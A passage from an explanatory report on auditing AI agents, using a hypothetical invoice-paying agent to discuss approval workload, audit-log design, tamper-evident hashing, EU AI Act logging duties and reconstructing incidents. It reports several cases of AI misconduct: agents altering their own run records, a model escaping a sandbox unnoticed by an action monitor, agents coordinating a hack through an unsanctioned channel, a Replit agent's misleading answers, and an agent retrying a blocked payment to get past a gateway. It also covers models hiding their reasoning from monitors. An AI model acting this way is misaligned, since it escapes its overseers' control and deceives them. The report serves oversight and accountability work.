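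Suppose the agent processes 400 invoices a day and makes five tool calls for each, or 2,000 actions in total. If the triggers escalate 2% of these actions, clerks receive 40 requests a day. If they take six minutes on each, enough to open the order and sometimes phone a supplier, the reviews take four hours a day.

Yan's participants spent 142 seconds on 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. Clerks working that fast would need almost four and a half hours a day to approve all 2,000 of the manufacturer's actions. In roughly the same time, they could spend six minutes on each of the 40 actions that matter most. At the 33 seconds that Hossain and colleagues measured for their best screen, approving everything would take more than 18 hours a day.

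The share of invoices escalated is the most important number to monitor. At 4%, the reviews fill an eight-hour day, and clerks will start to hurry when invoices pile up at the end of the month. At the error rate in the Aegis test, about 24 of the 40 requests would be false alarms. Correcting the rule that causes them would save more than two hours a day and make clerks less likely to get used to approving requests without thinking.

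The calculation shows whether clerks have time to check each invoice, but not whether they notice errors. To measure that, the manufacturer could adapt Anthropic's method and occasionally put a fake invoice into the queue, with the payment disabled. If clerks approve most of the fakes, the approval step isn't providing the protection the company is counting on.

### Which decisions should reach a person

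Frequent, repetitive checks are better left to software, which doesn't get tired. Fixed rules can compare every invoice with its order, and a classifier can look for dangerous actions that nobody listed in advance. Inside Anthropic, auto mode blocked an agent from taking full administrative control of an account when it was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data. A person working through a long series of prompts could easily have approved that action.

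People should handle the few decisions with large or irreversible effects, even if a classifier has already checked them. Anthropic's experiment is weak evidence against this because it tested quick approvals in the middle of other work, not review by a clerk who has six minutes, the original invoice and a phone. By phoning, the clerk can get information that neither the agent nor a classifier has, such as whether a supplier really changed its bank.

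Uncertain cases should also go to a person, provided that the reviewer is told what the system could not establish. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, and they suggest sending those cases to a reviewer with a description of the missing evidence. Blocking all of them is safe but also stops legitimate work. In their tests, when part of the record was missing, blocking every unknown case reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed to 76.7%.

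Automated checks look weakest at judging whether an action was authorised. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Yan's results suggest that people may not be much better at guessing what someone else authorised. But if the purchasing manager approves the $900 renewal, the company has authorised it, whereas a classifier or an accounts clerk can only estimate whether the manager would have said yes. Requests for new commitments should therefore go to someone with the power to make them.

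## What should an audit log of an agent contain?

If the purchasing manager approves the $900 subscription renewal, the bank statement will show only that $900 left the manufacturer's account. An audit log records the payment together with the agent's proposal, the rules the payment passed and the manager's approval. The manufacturer has to decide in advance what to log, because running the agent again may not recover a missing fact. As the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out, an agent can act differently when it receives the same prompt twice.

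### One payment, field by field

OpenAI gives a minimum list for such a log: who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the relevant context and policy, the tool call and its destination, any approvals and enforcement decisions, and the result and material effect. The versions of the model and the tool are worth adding, because a vendor can change either one. A complete entry for the chair payment could look like this:

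| Field | Entry for the chair payment | What the field is for |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | Entry 48213; 16 November 2026, 09:14:09 UTC | Puts events in order |
| Initiating principal | Clerk 17, accounts department | Shows whose authority the agent used |
| Agent | Invoice agent, version 3.2, on server AP-2 | Separates this agent's actions from those of clerks and other agents |
| Task and call | Task 5521, "process the morning's invoices"; call 38, no parent call | Links the entry to related records |
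| Model | Requested and responding model, both in the September version | Shows whether the agent's behaviour changed after an update |
| Tool | Submit payment, version 1.8 | Shows what the tool could do at the time |
| Context | Invoice F-2207, order 1184, supplier record 93 (revision 12) | Shows what the agent had read |
| Policy | Payment rules, version 14; all passed | Lets an auditor apply the rules then in force |
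| Arguments | Supplier 93; $3,200.00; reference "F-2207" | Shows exactly what the agent requested |
| Destination | Payment system; supplier's account ending 4471 | Shows where the money was to go |
| Approval | None needed below $10,000 | Shows whether a person had to approve, and who did |
| Decision | Allowed | Separates blocked attempts from completed actions |
| Result | Accepted as payment 77120 | Shows what the tool returned |
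| Material effect | $3,200.00 debited from the operating account | Shows what changed |
| Protection | Fingerprint of entry 48212; gateway's signature | Reveals later alterations |

The log needs separate fields for an action's result and its effect because a result of "accepted" shows only that the payment system took the request. If the bank then rejects the transfer, no money has moved.

The revision number of the supplier record matters for a similar reason. If an employee corrects the supplier's bank account in December, the record will no longer show the account that the agent looked up in November.

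If a rule depends on a field that all the relevant log entries omit, an auditor cannot tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that software can verify. Without invoice numbers, for example, an auditor could not distinguish a duplicate payment from two genuine payments of the same amount.

*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes recording each action before the call, after it and whenever it fails, with a link to the request that triggered it. For the chair payment, entry 48212 would record the attempt and entry 48213 the outcome. If the connection timed out in between, the manufacturer would know from the first entry to check with the bank before anyone tried again.

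The log should also record blocked calls. If the gateway refuses three versions of a payment and allows the fourth, a log of only completed payments would show one ordinary payment and omit the three refusals, which could be signs of an attempt to get around a rule.

### Four places to collect records

No single component has all the information in the sample entry. OpenAI describes what the gateway, the endpoint (the computer the agent runs on) and the harness each contribute. The system the agent acts on is a fourth source.

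| Collection point | What it can record about the chair payment | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The requested payment, the identities behind it, the rules applied and the decision | Actions that take another route |
| Endpoint | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | The purpose of those actions |
| Harness | The standing instructions, the invoice text, the model's responses and the credentials used | What happened inside the payment system |
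| Payment system | The payment, the receiving account and the time the money left | What the agent had read beforehand |

Differences between these records can reveal a problem. Suppose the payment system lists 61 payments from the agent's account one day, but the gateway lists 60. Either the agent reached the payment system by another route, or someone else used its credential. The endpoint's network records can help show which happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs. They also warn that tools may act outside the part of the system that a company monitors.

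The harness can also record the model's explanations of its choices. These may help an investigator decide where to look, but they are weak evidence, as the Replit agent's misleading answers showed. The agencies suggest flagging cases where an agent's observed behaviour differs from its stated intentions.

### Joining the records

Shared identifiers connect the four sets of records. When the clerk starts the morning's work, the harness numbers the task 5521, and every component includes that number in its records. The gateway also numbers each tool call and passes the call number to the payment system, which stores it with the payment. An investigator can then trace payment 77120 to call 38, and from there to the task, the clerk and the invoice.

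An old accounting program may have nowhere to store a call number. The manufacturer would then have to match records by supplier, amount, invoice number and time, which works less well if the computers' clocks show different times.

When one agent delegates to another, each call also needs the number of the call that led to it. Suppose the invoice agent asks a delivery agent whether the chairs arrived:

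| Call | Parent call | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | None | Invoice agent | Looks up order 1184 |
| 36 | None | Invoice agent | Asks the delivery agent about the order |
| 37 | 36 | Delivery agent | Reads delivery note 880 |
| 38 | None | Invoice agent | Submits the payment |

Without the parent number, the log would not connect the reading of the delivery note to the invoice agent's question. Nian and colleagues describe a similar gap, in which a log records one agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent started the task. Their gateway, Aegis, only partly solves this problem because it records the session and the agent that makes each call, but not the full chain of delegation.

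The harness or the gateway should assign these numbers and pass them on, because a model copying them from one message to the next could leave one out or invent one.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

A company that uses agents from several vendors will probably receive logs with different field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common formats for monitoring data. It represents a run as a trace made up of spans. Each span records one operation and can point to a parent span.

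OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for an agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the model requested and the model that responded. A company has to switch on recording of the standing instructions and the chat history. This default protects privacy, but the manufacturer then needs another way to record which invoice the agent read.

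The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are not yet stable. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" and had no official release.

According to Greptime (2026), recent versions have added tool-call details and conventions for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. One version also renamed the field that identifies the model's provider, so a search for the old name would miss every record written under the new one. The manufacturer can avoid this by translating incoming field names into its own fixed set and storing the version of the conventions with each record.

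The conventions also leave out much of what an auditor needs. The software company TinyFish points out that the agent fields identify the software that ran, but not who authorised it or under what constraints. The manufacturer itself would have to add the principal, the policy and the approval.

Monitoring systems also often keep only a sample of traces, and the conventions list fields that can help decide which traces to keep. A sample is enough to measure how fast an agent runs, but an audit log must record every payment the agent makes.

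### Protecting the log from changes

An agent or an insider who can edit the log can hide a bad payment. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, append-only storage, hash chaining and digital signatures. The manufacturer can combine the last three with limits on who can write and delete:

1. The gateway writes the entries, and the agent's account has no write access to the log.
2. The storage is append-only, so it accepts new entries but refuses to change or delete old ones.
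3. Each entry includes a hash, or fingerprint, of the entry before it.
4. The gateway signs each entry with a private key that neither the agent nor the log's administrators hold. An outside auditor can check the signature without trusting the manufacturer's systems.
5. Every hour, the gateway sends the latest fingerprint to a separate system with a different administrator.
6. A person other than the requester reviews any request to delete log entries before the system carries it out.

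A chain of three payments shows how the fingerprints work. Real systems use a hash function such as SHA-256, which processes the whole entry. This example uses a much simpler rule that multiplies the previous fingerprint by seven, adds the payment in dollars and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Payment | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,200 | 0 | 3,200 + 0 = 3,200 | 200 |
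| 2 | $9,450 | 200 | 9,450 + 1,400 = 10,850 | 850 |
| 3 | $1,275 | 850 | 1,275 + 5,950 = 7,225 | 225 |

Suppose an insider changes the second payment to $945. The calculation now gives 945 + 1,400 = 2,345, so the fingerprint should be 345, but the log still contains 850. If the insider replaces the 850 with 345, the third entry's fingerprint should then be 690, but the log still contains 225.

The insider could recalculate the third fingerprint too, making the chain consistent again. But the separate system would still have a copy of the original 225, which wouldn't match the altered chain. The insider also couldn't validly sign the altered entries without the gateway's key.

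The separate copy of the last fingerprint also reveals deletions from the end of the chain. If someone deletes the third and last entry, the first two still form a valid chain, and only the copy shows that an entry is missing.

The three-digit rule is easy to cheat, since changing $9,450 to $4,450 would leave the fingerprint at 850. With SHA-256, there is no publicly known practical way to find a second entry with the same fingerprint.

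These measures need not slow an agent much, since Aegis adds a few milliseconds to each call, including the time it takes to sign and chain its records. But the measures protect an entry only after the gateway has written it. An attacker who controls the gateway can write a false entry with a valid signature, which is another reason to compare the gateway's records with the payment system's.

### Volume, personal data and secrets

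Logging everything in full repeats a lot of text. If the harness sends the model the same 40 kilobytes of standing instructions and tool descriptions with each of 2,000 tool calls a day, a full log would store 80 megabytes of identical text daily. Storing that text once and putting only its fingerprint in each entry would take about a tenth of a megabyte.

The time people spend searching a large log is a bigger problem than storing it, since storage is cheap and one invoice agent will not fill a disk. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that long chains of reasoning and repetitive, loosely structured data make it hard to find what matters. They recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps the critical information, and tool results that people can read.

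Personal data is harder to handle. A supplier's email may contain an employee's mobile number or mention that someone is ill, and a sole trader's invoice may show a home address. If the log copies the whole email, the security team and outside auditors can read details that previously only the accounts department could see.

Secrets can get into logs when a tool returns a password in an error message or the harness records a request together with the credential it used. Anyone who can read the log could then use that credential until it expires. The log needs to record only the credential's identifier.

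Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries. The manufacturer could apply such methods as follows:

| Method | Use for the invoice agent | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recording | Log all the details of payments, but only document numbers for lookups | Nobody can recover a detail that the log left out |
| Redaction | Keep the last four digits of account numbers and remove anything that looks like a key | A filter may miss a secret in an unusual format |
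| References | Keep the invoice in an archive and put its number and fingerprint in the log | The entry is worth less if someone deletes the invoice |
| Encryption | Encrypt message text with a key that only two named people can use | Investigations take longer |
| Separate retention periods | Delete message text after six months but keep payment and approval records for years | A late investigation will lack the text |

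Redaction has to happen before the gateway calculates the fingerprint, because a later change would break the chain. If the manufacturer will delete some text later, it can store that text elsewhere and put only a fingerprint of it in the chain. Deleting the text then leaves the chain intact.

Someone can sometimes work out the original text from its fingerprint. For example, they could find a bank account number by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number until one matches. To prevent this, the system can add a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and delete that value when it deletes the text.

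All these methods can remove evidence an investigator will need. If a hidden instruction in a PDF misled the agent, a log without the original text may show the wrong payment but not its cause. OpenAI advises keeping references and information about decisions, while minimising and protecting the content. That is a sensible default, and the manufacturer can keep the original invoices in an archive with tighter access controls. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with data-protection rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. They also acknowledge that they have not established which privacy methods preserve enough detail for an audit.

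### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, which fall into two groups. The first, in Annex III of the Act, covers sensitive uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The second, linked to Annex I, covers AI in products that fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

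Three articles set out the main duties:

- Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. The purposes, as listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, include identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system once it is on the market.
- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the minimum as six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise.
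- Article 26 places a similar duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The appliedAI Institute also gives its minimum as six months.

Providers must also explain to deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the German data-protection blog datenschutz notizen. For most systems, Article 12 describes what the logs must make possible but does not specify which fields they must contain.

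An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties without changing the wording of the three articles. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products linked to Annex I (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A system on the market or in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

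The amendment also narrows the duties for some products. It moves machinery to a part of Annex I where the three logging articles do not apply directly. For certain other products, the European Commission can limit the requirements of Articles 12 and 19 where product law already gives equal or better protection.

These duties probably don't cover the invoice agent, because paying suppliers is not among the named uses, but they probably would cover an agent that screened the manufacturer's job applicants. Accounting and data-protection laws apply to the invoice agent either way, and accounting rules often require companies to keep payment records for years. The manufacturer would also need to keep its logs for longer than six months if it discovers missing goods only at an annual stocktake.

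## When can an AI action be reconstructed after the fact?

Suppose a stocktake in December shows that $14,000 worth of warehouse shelving never arrived. The invoice agent paid for it on 14 September, and the manufacturer still has the log. The payment can be reconstructed if the surviving records show what happened, in what context and under whose authority, and whether it complied with policy. Even a log with thousands of entries can lack some of this information.

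### Recording, replaying, explaining and reconstructing

Recording an action means storing facts about it, such as the time, the payee and the amount. A record of the shelving payment shows that $14,000 left the account, but may not show whether the agent had checked the delivery or whether anyone had approved the payment.

Replaying means running the agent again on the same task. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the agent may then act differently because the model's output is partly random, the text in its context window may differ, and the systems around it may have changed. The manufacturer can remove the last difference by giving the agent the stored responses from September instead of live data, which also stops the agent from paying the supplier again. Even then, a single replay shows only what the agent might have done.

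Repeated replays can test a suspected cause. Suppose someone finds a hidden instruction in the invoice. If the agent pays in 14 of 20 replays with the instruction and in none of 20 without it, the instruction probably contributed to the payment. The test requires the original documents, the same standing instructions and the same version of the model, which the provider may have withdrawn by December.

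Explaining an action means establishing why the model chose it. Asking the agent helps little, because the model has no record of the September run beyond what the harness stored. It would read the log and write a plausible account, as an outsider could.

Reconstructing an action means finding out enough about it to judge whether it complied with the rules and who was responsible. This requires good records, but it doesn't require replaying the action, and often doesn't require explaining why the model took it. For example, if a clerk had to approve a payment and nobody did, the payment broke the rule regardless of why the model made it.

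The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), defines auditability as a requirement that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, during and after a run. Because the definition includes decisions, Bengio and colleagues want developers to log the agent's reasoning as well, including the plans it rejected and the influence of the information it retrieved.

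Nian and colleagues set a narrower standard for records, which need to cover the actions that matter to a policy, such as tool calls, approvals and delegations, but not everything that happens inside the model. A company can test whether it meets this standard, but nobody yet has a reliable way to verify a record of a model's decisions.

### Five conditions for a verdict

An audit, as Nian and colleagues describe it, should end in a verdict with five parts:

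V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is either "comply" or "violate", r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the protection of the evidence. Each part depends on a separate condition, which has two measures.

| Condition | Question about the shelving payment | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability (s) | What did the agent do? | Action coverage: the share of relevant actions in the record. Record fidelity: the average share of required fields that survive for each recorded action |
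| Lifecycle coverage (c) | What led up to the payment? | Phase coverage: the share of the run's phases in the record. Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability (ν) | Did the payment break a rule? | Decidability rate: the share of rules that the record can settle. Detection latency: the time from a violation until the record can reveal it |
| Responsibility attribution (r) | Who started, made and approved the payment? | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions that an auditor can trace all the way back to whoever started them. Chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
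| Evidence integrity (σ) | Could someone have altered the record? | Integrity strength: one of four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. Verification cost: the time needed to check the whole record |

The paired measures detect different faults. A log that records that each tool call took place, but almost nothing else about it, has an action coverage of 1 and a record fidelity close to 0. A log that covers nine of ten phases may be missing one step or a thousand, depending on the length of the missing phase.

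The other four conditions depend on evidence integrity, because an auditor cannot rely on a log that somebody may have rewritten. Policy checkability also depends on the record including the actions and phases. Responsibility is separate from policy checkability, because a log may be enough to prove that a payment broke a rule but not to show who caused it.

To apply the framework, a company sets a required level for seven of the ten measures. A run is auditable only if it meets all seven, so a digitally signed log cannot make up for a missing approver. The other three measures, detection latency, chain depth and verification cost, affect how long an audit takes and how much work it requires, but not whether it is possible. For example, if delivery records are added to the main log only on Fridays, a payment made on Monday for undelivered goods can go undetected for four days, but the auditor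 can still find it.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they give no guidance on where to set the required levels. They also argue only informally that five conditions are enough. An agent that controls machinery, for instance, might need a sixth.

### The shelving payment in numbers

The September run contained ten relevant actions. One is missing from the main log because the delivery agent, which the invoice agent consults, keeps its own records.

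| | Action | In the log? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The invoice agent reads the supplier's email | Yes |
| 2 | It opens the invoice | Yes |
| 3 | It looks up the purchase order | Yes |
| 4 | It looks up the supplier's record | Yes |
| 5 | It asks the delivery agent whether the shelving arrived | Yes |
| 6 | The delivery agent reads the delivery note | No |
| 7 | The invoice agent requests a payment of $14,000 | Yes |
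| 8 | A clerk approves the request | Yes, but without the clerk's name |
| 9 | The gateway submits the payment | Yes |
| 10 | The invoice agent emails a confirmation to the supplier | Yes |

The manufacturer requires six fields in each entry: the time, the agent and its task, the tool, the arguments, the result and the approver. For a lookup, the approver field should read "none needed". But whoever set up the log left that field out of every entry.

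action coverage = 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90

record fidelity = 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83

The auditor then tries to apply four rules:

| Rule | Fields it needs | Can the log settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only the account in the supplier's record | Arguments of the payment, result of the supplier lookup | Yes |
| Pay no more than the price on the order | Arguments of the payment, result of the order lookup | Yes |
| Look up the order before requesting a payment | Tool, time | Yes |
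| Have a named clerk approve any payment above $10,000 | Arguments of the payment, approver | No |

decidability rate = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75

The auditor can trace responsibility for seven of the ten actions to the clerk who started the task. There is no record of the delivery note being read, and the records of the approval and the payment it released don't name the approver. Attribution completeness is therefore 0.70.

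Nobody can tell from the log what the delivery note said or who approved the payment, the two facts that matter most after the stocktake, yet none of these figures looks alarming. The measures give every action and every rule the same weight, so a missing approval lowers the figures no more than a missing email. The decidability rate also depends on which rules the company counts. If the manufacturer adds a rule that the delivery agent must read a delivery note before each payment, the rate falls to 3 ÷ 5, or 0.60, although the log is the same. It would be better to calculate the figures separately for payments and require perfect scores there.

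### A blocked attempt that the log omits

Now suppose the agent made two other requests just before the one the clerk approved. It first asked to pay the $14,000 into a new account printed on the invoice. After the gateway blocked that request, the agent tried the same account under a shortened supplier name, and the gateway blocked that too. The gateway in this example logs only the requests it allows or holds.

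The original run had four phases: reading (actions 1 and 2), checking (3 to 6), approval (7 and 8) and completion (9 and 10). The checking phase counts as observed even though one of its actions is missing, because the log still shows that the phase took place. The blocked attempt and the retry each add a one-action phase.

| Measure | Original run | Run with the blocked attempt and retry |
|---|---|---|
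| Action coverage | 9 of 10 = 0.90 | 9 of 12 = 0.75 |
| Record fidelity | 5 of 6 = 0.83 | 5 of 6 = 0.83 |
| Phase coverage | 4 of 4 = 1.00 | 4 of 6 = 0.67 |
| Gap burden | None | 2 actions |
| Decidability rate | 3 of 4 = 0.75 | 3 of 4 = 0.75 |
| Attribution completeness | 7 of 10 = 0.70 | 7 of 12 = 0.58 |

Both runs leave the same nine entries, ending with an approved payment to the right account, so an auditor cannot tell the runs apart. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent sends an email after a policy check blocked an earlier version.

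Nobody can calculate action coverage or phase coverage from the log alone, because the log does not show how many actions are missing from it. The manufacturer can calculate both measures for a test run in which it knows every action, or estimate them by comparing the log with records from other systems.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that phase coverage does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that the log may need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Consecutive call numbers would also help, because an auditor who sees the log jump from call 6 to call 9 knows that two calls are missing.

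### One missing field, many undecidable rules

An auditor who checks a log against a rule that software can evaluate will reach one of three results: the run complied, the run violated the rule, or the log is not enough to tell which. Nian and colleagues write the third result as ⊥ and prove when it must occur.

To settle a rule, an auditor needs each field the rule requires to survive in the record of at least one step in the run that could help to settle it. If a required field is missing from the records of all those steps, the auditor cannot settle the rule and the outcome is ⊥.

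Nian and colleagues say themselves that this is not a deep result. Its practical importance is that the fault lies in the format of the record. If the manufacturer makes 300 payments above $10,000 in a year and the log has no approver field, it has 300 payments for which it cannot prove compliance. The missing field also defeats every other rule about approvers, for example that:

- the clerk who started a task must not approve its payments;
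- payments above $50,000 need two different approvers;
- no clerk may approve more than 80 payments in a day.

Before the agent makes any payments, the manufacturer can therefore check its log format by listing the fields each rule needs and looking for any the format lacks.

A log can pass this check and still not show whether a rule was followed. Suppose the format has an approver field, but the software fills it in for one large payment and leaves it blank for another. The proof does not apply, because the field appears somewhere in the log, but the auditor still cannot tell whether the second payment followed the rule. An entry can also be too vague to use, such as "accounts department" where the rule requires a name.

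Other records can sometimes supply what the log lacks. Sign-in data from the approval system might show that only one clerk was signed in when someone approved the shelving payment. But if three were signed in, the manufacturer would have to rely on the clerks' memories of a click three months earlier.

The proof covers only rules that software can check. It does not help with a rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify a customer", where two auditors with a perfect log could still disagree about whether an action broke it.

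### How common the gaps are

The best-known figure in this area is the 617 security findings that Nian and colleagues report from a scan of six open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. Their program, Agent Audit, analyses source code without running it. It rated 269 of the findings critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier. Of all 617 findings, 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

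Nian and colleagues treat these flaws as a sign of poor auditability because a system needs basic security before anyone can trust its records. For example, if agents do not authenticate each other, a log entry may name the wrong agent. The argument is reasonable, but the scan did not measure any of the five conditions, and the safety of a project's tools does not determine whether it keeps good logs.

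A raw count can also overstate the problem. When a later version of the program scanned OpenClaw, an open-source assistant with a marketplace for add-ons, it produced 680 findings and automatically classed 615 of them as likely false alarms. Most of these arose because OpenClaw deliberately trusts its extensions, so the share of false alarms may not be the same in the other six projects. The 617 findings are still evidence of weak security in public agent code, but they are of little use for estimating how many actions an auditor could reconstruct.

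One of the OpenClaw findings was an add-on that instructed the agent to edit its own memory file, which influences its behaviour in later sessions. If something similar happened to the invoice agent in August, the September log could show an ordinary run even though an unrecorded note in the agent's memory had caused a bad payment. The log should therefore identify which version of its memory the agent used. This matters even without an attacker, because an agent that serves several clerks may apply a note from one clerk's task to another's.

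Nian and colleagues also compared earlier research and tools against the five conditions. None met all five, and only two offered any protection against tampering. This comparison is closer to a direct measurement, although it depends on the researchers' own reading of what each work specifies. They have not yet fully audited a deployed system, and they examined no commercial agents, some of which may have better records than public code suggests.

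### When the log is lost

An agent's output often remains after its log is gone. For instance, an employee may paste a summary written by several agents into an email, and the email won't show which agent wrote which part. Nian and colleagues describe a method, implicit execution tracing, that can partly recover this information from the text.

Each agent has a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities with which its model chooses words, without readers noticing. An auditor who has the keys can later score each stretch of the text against every key. The points where the best match changes show where one agent's contribution ends and another's begins.

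In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 81.8–86.7% of tokens (the word fragments that models produce) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, it identified the right agent only 21.5–24.5% of the time, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. These are different measures of accuracy, so the drop cannot be attributed solely to removing the identifiers. Still, without identifiers the method was right less than a quarter of the time, which is too unreliable to establish which agent was responsible for a payment.

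Even the higher accuracy would help little with the invoice agent, because a payment request consists of a supplier number, an amount and an invoice number, with no choice of words in which to hide a signal. The manufacturer would also have to set up the keys before the run and control how the model selects its words, which a company that buys responses from a provider usually cannot do. Identifying who wrote a text also does not establish whether an action complied with a rule.

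The manufacturer also cannot repair weak evidence after the event. Analysis cannot recover a field that left no trace anywhere. Signing the September log in December would prove that nobody has changed it since December, but it would not rule out that an insider altered it in October.

### What a reasoning trace can prove

The manufacturer may be able to show that a payment broke a rule without knowing why the agent made it. But to prevent a repeat, it needs to know whether the agent misread a document, treated a forged one as genuine or knowingly worked around a limit. The obvious source to check is the reasoning trace, the text in which many models work through a problem before they act.

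If the log is protected against changes, a stored trace proves that the model produced the text in it before the payment. If the trace quotes a line from the delivery note, it shows that the agent had the note's contents by then. If the model proposes in the trace to shorten a supplier's name to get past the gateway, the investigator has a specific suspicion, which the payment requests can confirm.

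Statements in a trace can be false. If an agent writes "I have checked the delivery", that is weak evidence that it checked anything, so the investigator should look for a record of the lookup itself. The reasons given in a trace may also not be the ones that produced the action, because a model can do much of its reasoning without writing it down.

Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used no written working to solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the earlier models tested, the limit was about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's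 *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and deciding whether to pay an invoice is a different task from solving a maths problem. But a clerk needs only a few minutes to make that decision, so a capable model could probably make it without leaving its real reasons in the trace.

AISI found that recent models are also better at leaving a specified subject out of their written reasoning when a tester tells them to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. It has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told they were being monitored.

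In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied OpenAI's training methods and found that better basic training improved models' ability to reason without written steps, while later stages of training could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would work, but they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

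Investigators can therefore learn much more from an incriminating reasoning trace than from one that mentions nothing suspicious. OpenAI reports that agents running on GPT-6 Astra tried to alter their own run records and that their reasoning remained transparent as they did so, as 凤凰网科技 also notes. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

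Records of actions have weaknesses too. In AISI's least secure simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the agent's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model's safeguards were switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, treats monitoring an agent in use and investigating an incident afterwards as separate activities. An investigator has an easier task than this monitor, which has to detect that something is wrong while the agent works. The manufacturer's investigator already knows that the shelving is missing and can spend a week on one payment.

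O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability. This is too pessimistic for the rule about named approvers, because a complete log would show whether the rule was followed, even without a reasoning trace. Their concern is stronger where blame depends on purpose. If the agent shortened the supplier's name, the log can show that it did so, but not whether it was evading the gateway or had copied the name from a badly printed invoice.

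### How responsibility gets lost between agents

Even if each agent has a good log, the logs may not show which agent made a mistake. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of a payment approval split between planning, retrieval and execution agents. Each agent makes some of the decisions, and an error may also come from a choice the designers made.

The shelving payment could have gone wrong in this way if the manufacturer had split the work among three agents. Suppose the delivery note said the driver found the warehouse closed and took the shelving back.

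| Agent | Its own log | Its possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | "Check for a delivery note, then pay" | It asked whether a note existed, not whether the goods had arrived |
| Retrieval agent | "Delivery note found for order 1102" | It did not report what the note said |
| Execution agent | "Delivery confirmed, payment requested" | It took the existence of a note as proof of delivery |

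Every agent did roughly what the previous one asked, and no single log contains an obvious error. The designers may also be partly responsible if they gave the retrieval agent a reply format that couldn't include the outcome of a delivery.

To sort this out, an investigator needs the messages between the agents and the source of each claim in them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a unified log of all exchanges between agents, and want agents to cite sources for the key parts of their answers. With such a citation, the investigator could follow "delivery confirmed" back to the delivery note and read the line about the closed warehouse. An ordinary trace is less useful here because, as Nian and colleagues point out, it records what each step did but not what the step relied on.

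They also note that responsibility does not always form a chain. When several components jointly produce an outcome, the investigator has to recover the part of the network through which they influenced each other. Here that part includes all three agents and the reply format, so a report blaming only the execution agent, which sent the payment request, would be misleading.

Bengio and colleagues make whoever operates the software that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping the records coherent. That works if the manufacturer runs all three agents. If the retrieval agent belongs to a logistics company, each company holds part of the evidence and may not want to share it. Nian and colleagues list as an open problem how parties with partial records can reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing everything.

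Agents may also communicate outside the channels that a company logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

Legal responsibility can be much clearer than the technical cause. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in Britain, has reminded firms using AI agents that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. A firm can therefore know who must answer to the regulator without knowing which agent was faulty, but it has to identify the fault before it can fix it. If the manufacturer replaced the execution agent and kept the reply format, the next failed delivery could lead to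 the same payment.

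## What should happen when an agent does something it should not?

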